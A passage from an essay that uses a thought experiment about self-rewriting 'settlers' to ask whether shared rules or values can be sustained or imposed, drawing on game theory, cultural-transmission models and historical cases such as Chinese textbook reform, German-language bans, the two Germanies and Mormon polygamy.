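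Economists have studied less extreme cases. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) mentions models in which players can revise their commitments only at fixed times, at random moments, or at some cost. Each suggests a limit on rewriting that would make reading worthwhile. If rewriting himself costs Ben more than the 2 he would gain, Ada can rely on what she read. If settlers can rewrite themselves only on the first of the month, a reading taken on the second stays accurate for several weeks.

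Ada could also ask for a stronger proof, one showing that Ben won't defect however he rewrites himself before Friday. This seems possible for a simple program with no outside input. It would be much harder for a being that reads books and talks to strangers, because the proof would have to cover everything he might learn that week. Even reading Ben's current code may be too much to ask, since *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing one's strategy or source code may be impractical.

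The settlers could copy Tennenholtz's arrangement instead. Ada and Ben would each write a program to act for them in one deal, and give it to a machine that neither can alter. Ben could then rewrite himself as often as he liked without changing his program. Such programs might also limit the damage when bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that renegotiate when their demands conflict, so that the two sides don't necessarily end up with nothing. But a machine can transfer money more easily than it can make Ben spend the winter repairing firebreaks, and somebody has to keep the other settlers from tampering with it.

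### The least that rules require

Common rules therefore don't need shared values, but the settlers must care somewhat about the future unless a sealed machine makes their decisions. They must also have something to lose that others can take away. Settlers who have made themselves content with any treatment, like the hedonistic Ada who rated every life at 100, have no selfish reason to keep a rule.

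Secret change must also be limited. Suppose that in each round there is a chance h that Ben rewrites himself into a permanent cheat. If Ada sees the change at once, she can defect in time, and the change only shortens their partnership. The effective weight is then δ(1 − h), which must be at least 0.5. If she finds out only when he cheats her, she also gets nothing in that round, so she can tolerate only a smaller h.

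| Ada's δ | Highest h at which she cooperates, if she sees the change at once | If she finds out by being cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 32% |

A rule is harder to sustain when parties hide changes to their preferences, but even visible changes can destroy it if they happen often enough. Greater patience partly offsets both secrecy and frequent change.

These requirements fall well short of a shared value. If Ada cares about her own future and Ben about his, their preferences are similar but rank some outcomes in opposite ways, as with two people who each want to be rich. They disagree even about who should be able to change in secret, because each would most like to be the only one. Both may accept the limits, but only in order to bind the other.

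The requirements are also easier to keep than shared values. Patience helps with almost any goal, so a settler who stops caring about forests and starts caring about music will usually stay patient. But a settler who comes to care only about this afternoon has no reason to become patient again, and might reasonably feel that nothing is wrong. The others could avoid a few settlers like this, but the rules would fail if most settlers changed this way.

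The settlers could guard against this by forbidding anyone to cut their δ below 0.5. This would make everyone alike in one small respect, and someone would have to inspect every settler's mind to enforce it. Selfish inspectors might take bribes to look away, so, as with the council's officers, it would help if the inspectors shared at least one value, a wish for the rules to hold for everyone.

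## What attempts to impose values on people have shown

Governments have often tried to make people want the same things by rewriting textbooks, banning languages from schools, imprisoning men for having several wives, and giving defeated countries new constitutions. These cases are the best real evidence on whether a council could make the settlers alike, but the evidence is partial because people can't rewrite themselves at will and rulers can't inspect minds. People who objected to a school lesson couldn't lock in their old values, and people who wanted to please the government could often change only what they said.

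Most of the policies also aimed at children, who have few settled values to defend, whereas a new copy of Ada starts with all of her preferences. Much of the evidence comes from political surveys, and the answers reflect beliefs about facts and views about means as well as final preferences. A teacher may find it much easier to convince students that officials are honest than to change how much they care about honesty.

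### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China gave its high schools new politics textbooks, and officials said openly that they wanted the books to shape students' views. Provinces switched in different years, and only students just starting high school got the new books, so students in the same province who started a year apart could study quite different material.

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used these differences in timing to measure the books' effects. In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, who came from 29 provinces. They compared students who had used the new books with students from the same province who had used the old ones, and used the other provinces to account for changes that would have happened anyway.

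The government got much of what it wanted. Students who used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without limits. Most of these shifts were between 10% and 20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the students' answers varied.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people the books won over among those who wouldn't otherwise have held a view. If 40 students in 100 would have trusted the police anyway and the books won over five more, the rate would be 5/60, or about 8%. The median rate across all the questions was also about 8%. That is high compared with the 3% to 8% that earlier researchers found for the American channel Fox News, but the books still failed to persuade most of the students who wouldn't otherwise have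 held the views. If a council won over 8% of the remaining dissenters in each generation, it would need more than eight generations to halve their number, even if their families never resisted.

The books were less effective where the government wanted something closer to a change in values. Students didn't become significantly more attached to China, or significantly more likely to see its ethnic groups as one people. Their support for protecting the environment fell slightly, if it changed at all. The environmental result is hard to interpret, because the books may not have emphasized the environment much, and students may have thought that protecting it would slow economic growth.

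EconPol's *Do School Curricula Matter to Students in the Long Run?*, from a European network of policy researchers, describes the effects of teaching more about evolution in American schools. Students became more likely to believe in evolution as adults and to choose careers in the life sciences, but they didn't become less religious or change their politics.

Cantoni and colleagues found several signs that the Chinese students weren't just giving the answers they thought were safe. About 65% gave local government a score of 3 or less out of 5. Students who disliked taking risks, and so had more reason to hide their views, responded to the books much as the others did. Trust in banks and foreign investors didn't rise along with trust in officials.

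The survey found little effect on behaviour, except that students who had used the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks and bonds. *Curriculum, Political Participation, and Career Choice* (Li, Luo and Wang, 2025) found larger effects in a national survey of college students. The new books made students 14% more likely to join the Communist Party and 15% more likely to get a state-sector job after graduating. But Party membership can help a career, so some may have joined without believing much of what they had read.

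The ability to change one's own preferences would probably make little difference to the effects on belief. Ada could fix her love of the forest in place and still read the council's textbook, come to trust the council, and let it manage the forest. The effects on careers could grow, because a settler who wanted a council job could make itself a sincere supporter the night before the interview.

### A ban that made people more German

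After the First World War, several American states barred German from their schools. In 1919 alone, sixteen states made English the only language of instruction. Fouka (2020), in *Backlash*, studied how people affected by the bans on German behaved later in life. They were less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, more likely to marry other German Americans, and more likely to give their children distinctly German names. The states had wanted to make them more American and seem to have done the opposite. These choices are better evidence than survey answers because hardly anyone would make them to mislead a researcher.

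Other researchers found almost no effect from similar laws, which required English-only teaching, according to a news item from SIOE, a society for economists and others who study institutions. On average, immigrant children in states with such laws were no more or less likely to speak English, stay in school, or serve in the army in the Second World War. The laws did improve English literacy for some, including children whose parents couldn't read.

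The two results may be consistent. Fouka studied a group whose language the states had singled out, while the other researchers studied immigrant children of many origins. Their measure of army service also included draftees, while Fouka counted volunteers. Immigrant children also seem to have been picking up American ways quickly without any law, so the laws could have had little further effect.

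In a later presentation, Fouka (2023) noted that such policies have had mixed results elsewhere. Schools did make people more alike in nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia. For the American bans, she compared Sunday schools and German-language church services in states with and without a ban, and treated the differences as direct evidence that parents made up for what the schools had stopped teaching.

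The ability to rewrite preferences would make this kind of resistance firmer. A German-American mother in 1920 could send her son to Sunday school, but she couldn't be sure it would work. A settler who resented a ban on its language could make itself love the language twice as much, and make the change permanent. But a settler who treated the language as a matter of taste, as Gibbard treated spinach, could drop it without regret. A ban might therefore leave the settlement with some members who had given in completely and others who never would.

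### Why minorities try harder

Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, explained how a minority can outlast pressure from the people around it. In their model, each parent has one child, and each child ends up with one of two traits, i or j. A parent with trait i first tries to pass it on directly and succeeds with probability d_i. If this fails, the child copies someone picked at random from the whole population. If a share q_i of the population has trait i, the chance that this parent's child also has it is:

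P_ii = d_i + (1 − d_i)q_i

The share of people with trait i then changes over time at the rate:

dq_i/dt = q_i(1 − q_i)[d_i(q_i) − d_j(1 − q_i)]

The group whose parents more often succeed in passing on their preference becomes a larger share of the population. If forest lovers were always better at this than music lovers, whatever the size of the two groups, everyone would eventually love the forest.

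Diversity lasts if family and society are what Bisin and Verdier call cultural substitutes, meaning that parents try less hard to pass on their trait the more common it is, and stop trying when everyone has it. Parents in a large majority can rely on teachers and neighbours to pass it on, while parents in a small minority know that their child will probably lose the trait unless they pass it on themselves. Bisin and Verdier proved that if both groups behave like this, the population moves towards the same mixture from any starting point where both traits are present.

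In a presentation on the model, the economist Doruk Cetemen gives a formula for that mixture. For forest lovers and music lovers, it is:

q* = V_f/(V_f + V_m)

Here V_f is how much more a forest lover values having a child who loves the forest than one who loves music, and V_m is the equivalent for music lovers. If V_f is 0.6 and V_m is 0.3, the forest lovers should end up as two thirds of the population. When their share is q, forest-loving parents succeed with probability 0.6(1 − q) and music-loving parents with probability 0.3q. If the forest lovers start at 5%, they grow to about 8% in one generation and 55% in ten, and if they start at 95%, they shrink to 77% in ten.

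Now suppose a council that prefers music makes sure that every child whose parents fail to pass on their own preference copies a music-loving teacher. Forest-loving parents try harder, because they can no longer count on their neighbours to pass on a love of the forest. The table shows the chance that a forest lover's child will also love the forest.

| Forest lovers' share | Before the policy | After it, if parents don't respond | After it, if parents try harder |
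|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 30% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 54% | 60% |

In the larger group, the parents' extra effort cancels most of the policy's effect. In the smaller group, the policy slightly increases the chance that a child will love the forest. Fouka explains the American backlash in much the same way, and adds that children's influence on one another can amplify the backlash.

The model assumes that parents care about their children but judge the children's choices by the parents' own preferences, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents judge their later selves the same way. In another paper, Bisin and Verdier (2001) considered parents who judge a child's life by the child's preferences, and found that diversity then disappears. The settlement's hedonistic members would be parents of this second kind, so they could all end up alike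 even without a council.

If settlers multiply by copying themselves, and every copy keeps its original's preferences, they don't need to make any effort to pass those preferences on. In that case d is 1 for both groups, so the rate of change is zero and a split of 600 to 400 would stay as it was. The council's teachers would have nobody to teach. But the minority would lose the advantage it has in the model. If half its members died in an accident, it wouldn't recover its share by trying harder to pass on its preferences.

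*Economics of cultural change* (2025) extends the model by letting people switch traits under peer influence and letting parents decide how open their children will be to others. In the long run, either one trait takes over or both survive, in groups that mix or in groups that avoid each other. Settlers could set their own openness exactly, and those most afraid of losing their values would probably choose to keep to themselves.

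### Two Germanies

From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist government that controlled much of the economy and redistributed income heavily, while West Germans lived in a market economy. The Allies had agreed on the border between them in 1944, as the edge of the future Soviet occupation zone, so people hadn't sorted themselves by their values when it was drawn. *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared the two groups after reunification, using a large household survey that asked how far the state should be responsible for people's financial security. East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, especially older East Germans, who had spent longer under communism.

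The difference remained when Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for what each group stood to gain from state support. In an early version of the paper, they calculated that the two groups' preferences would take one to two generations to converge completely.

Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, found that 27 years after reunification East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans. The gap was narrowing, but more and more slowly, as it would if it shrank by a fixed proportion. A gap of 100 that lost a quarter of its size every decade would fall by 25, then 19, then 14, and would never quite close. Even young East Germans favoured the state more, which Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln attributed to parents passing on their preferences.

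It is hard to say how much of this the government achieved on purpose. The National Bureau of Economic Research paper *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* cites two possible explanations. Schools taught the virtues of communism, but people may also have become used to a large public sector. Roughly three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and many of them probably disliked the system more than those who stayed. Support for state pensions is also partly a view about means. Someone in Leipzig and someone in Munich may both want old people to live comfortably but disagree about who would provide for them better.

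Beings that could rewrite themselves might converge much faster than humans do, or not at all. A settler who moved west and felt out of place could adopt its neighbours' views in a day. But a settler who was happy with its old views would have no reason to change them, and could protect them from its neighbours' gradual influence. The gap between settlers' and neighbours' views would probably shrink quickly at first, as the uncomfortable settlers changed, and then stop shrinking.

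### Saying one thing and wanting another

In 1989, East Germany's government lost control within weeks. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, and perhaps 300,000 marched there two weeks later. Almost nobody had predicted this, and apparently most of the marchers hadn't either. The economist Timur Kuran attributed such surprises to preference falsification, in which people hide what they want because they fear how others will react. A population can then look united when most of it privately disagrees.

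In Kuran's explanation, each person weighs the discomfort of pretending against the risk of being honest, and that risk falls as more people speak out. Suppose ten settlers privately oppose the council. One will speak out alone, two will speak once two others have, and the remaining seven will speak only after larger numbers have, from three others up to nine, with one settler at each number. Only the first settler speaks, so the council looks safe.

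If one of the two settlers waiting for two others to protest becomes slightly braver and needs only one, it joins the first protester. The other follows, then the settler waiting for three, and soon all ten are protesting. Nobody's opinion of the council has changed, but a survey taken the day before would have found only one dissenter.

The theory is hard to test because researchers can't see the private preferences it relies on. People also have reason to lie after a revolution, when it is safer to say they had always opposed the old government. The German surveys suggest that not all support for communist values was pretence, since people who had rejected communist rule still held some views it had encouraged.

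If the settlers could see one another's preferences, they would know how many of them opposed the council, and a hidden majority could act at once. But if only the council could see them, it could deal with dissenters one at a time before they found each other.

Dissenters who can rewrite their preferences could also stop pretending by making themselves agree. Suppose hiding her views causes Ada 3 units of discomfort a year, and being ready to help restore the forest if the council fell would be worth 50 units to her. If she thinks the council has a 2% chance of falling in any year, the average benefit of staying a secret dissenter is only 1 unit a year, less than the discomfort. She may then do better, even by her present preferences, to rewrite herself to agree with the council. If the chance is 10%, being ready is worth 5 units a year and she should go on pretending.

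A council that looked secure could therefore win sincere converts, which would make it more secure, while people under a council that looked shaky would still be waiting for it to fall. This is one way that people's ability to change their own preferences could help a ruler who couldn't change those preferences for them.

### When imposed changes lasted

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the Mormon Church's abandonment of polygamy as an example of conformity changing belief. The change began under heavy government coercion. An 1882 federal law made it a crime to live with more than one wife and took the vote from men who did. An 1887 law dissolved the Church as a legal corporation and let the government seize much of its property. More than a thousand men went to prison. In 1890 the Church's president announced that he would obey the law and advised members to do the same.

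At first the change was partly pretence. Some Church leaders went on approving plural marriages in secret. The Church made a second declaration against them in 1904 and later expelled members who entered new ones. Small groups that refused to give up polygamy broke away, and some still practise it. Most descendants of those who stayed came to disapprove of it sincerely.

This was easier than changing a whole set of values because the government demanded an end to only one practice, which most Mormon men had never followed, and left the rest of the religion alone. The order to stop also came from leaders whom members believed God was guiding, so someone who wanted above all to obey God could give up polygamy without changing that preference. Settlers in the same position could make the change in an afternoon rather than decades, but those who broke away could make their own views permanent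 just as quickly.

Germany and Japan changed much more after 1945. Allied occupiers put leaders on trial, rewrote schoolbooks and broke up old centres of power. American officials drafted Japan's new constitution, which took effect in 1947 and renounced war. West Germans wrote their own in 1949, under Allied supervision. Japan regained its independence in 1952 and West Germany regained most of its own in 1955, and both remained democracies although they could have chosen otherwise.

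These are probably the strongest cases for imposition, but conditions favored the occupiers. The old governments had promised national greatness and brought ruin, so total defeat discredited them by their own standards. Both countries had some earlier experience of elections and parties, and both grew rich quickly in the following decades under American military protection. Many people may have still wanted a strong and respected country but decided that trade was a better way to get one than war. A settler could make the same change without rewriting any of its final preferences.

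Generational change also helped the occupiers. Many adults who had believed in the old order never fully gave it up, and some West Germans still spoke well of the 1930s years after the war. But those adults eventually died, and their children grew up with different schools, newspapers and neighbours. The settlers may never grow old, and if they don't, a minority that had locked its values in place would still want what the council had tried to remove, even a thousand years later.
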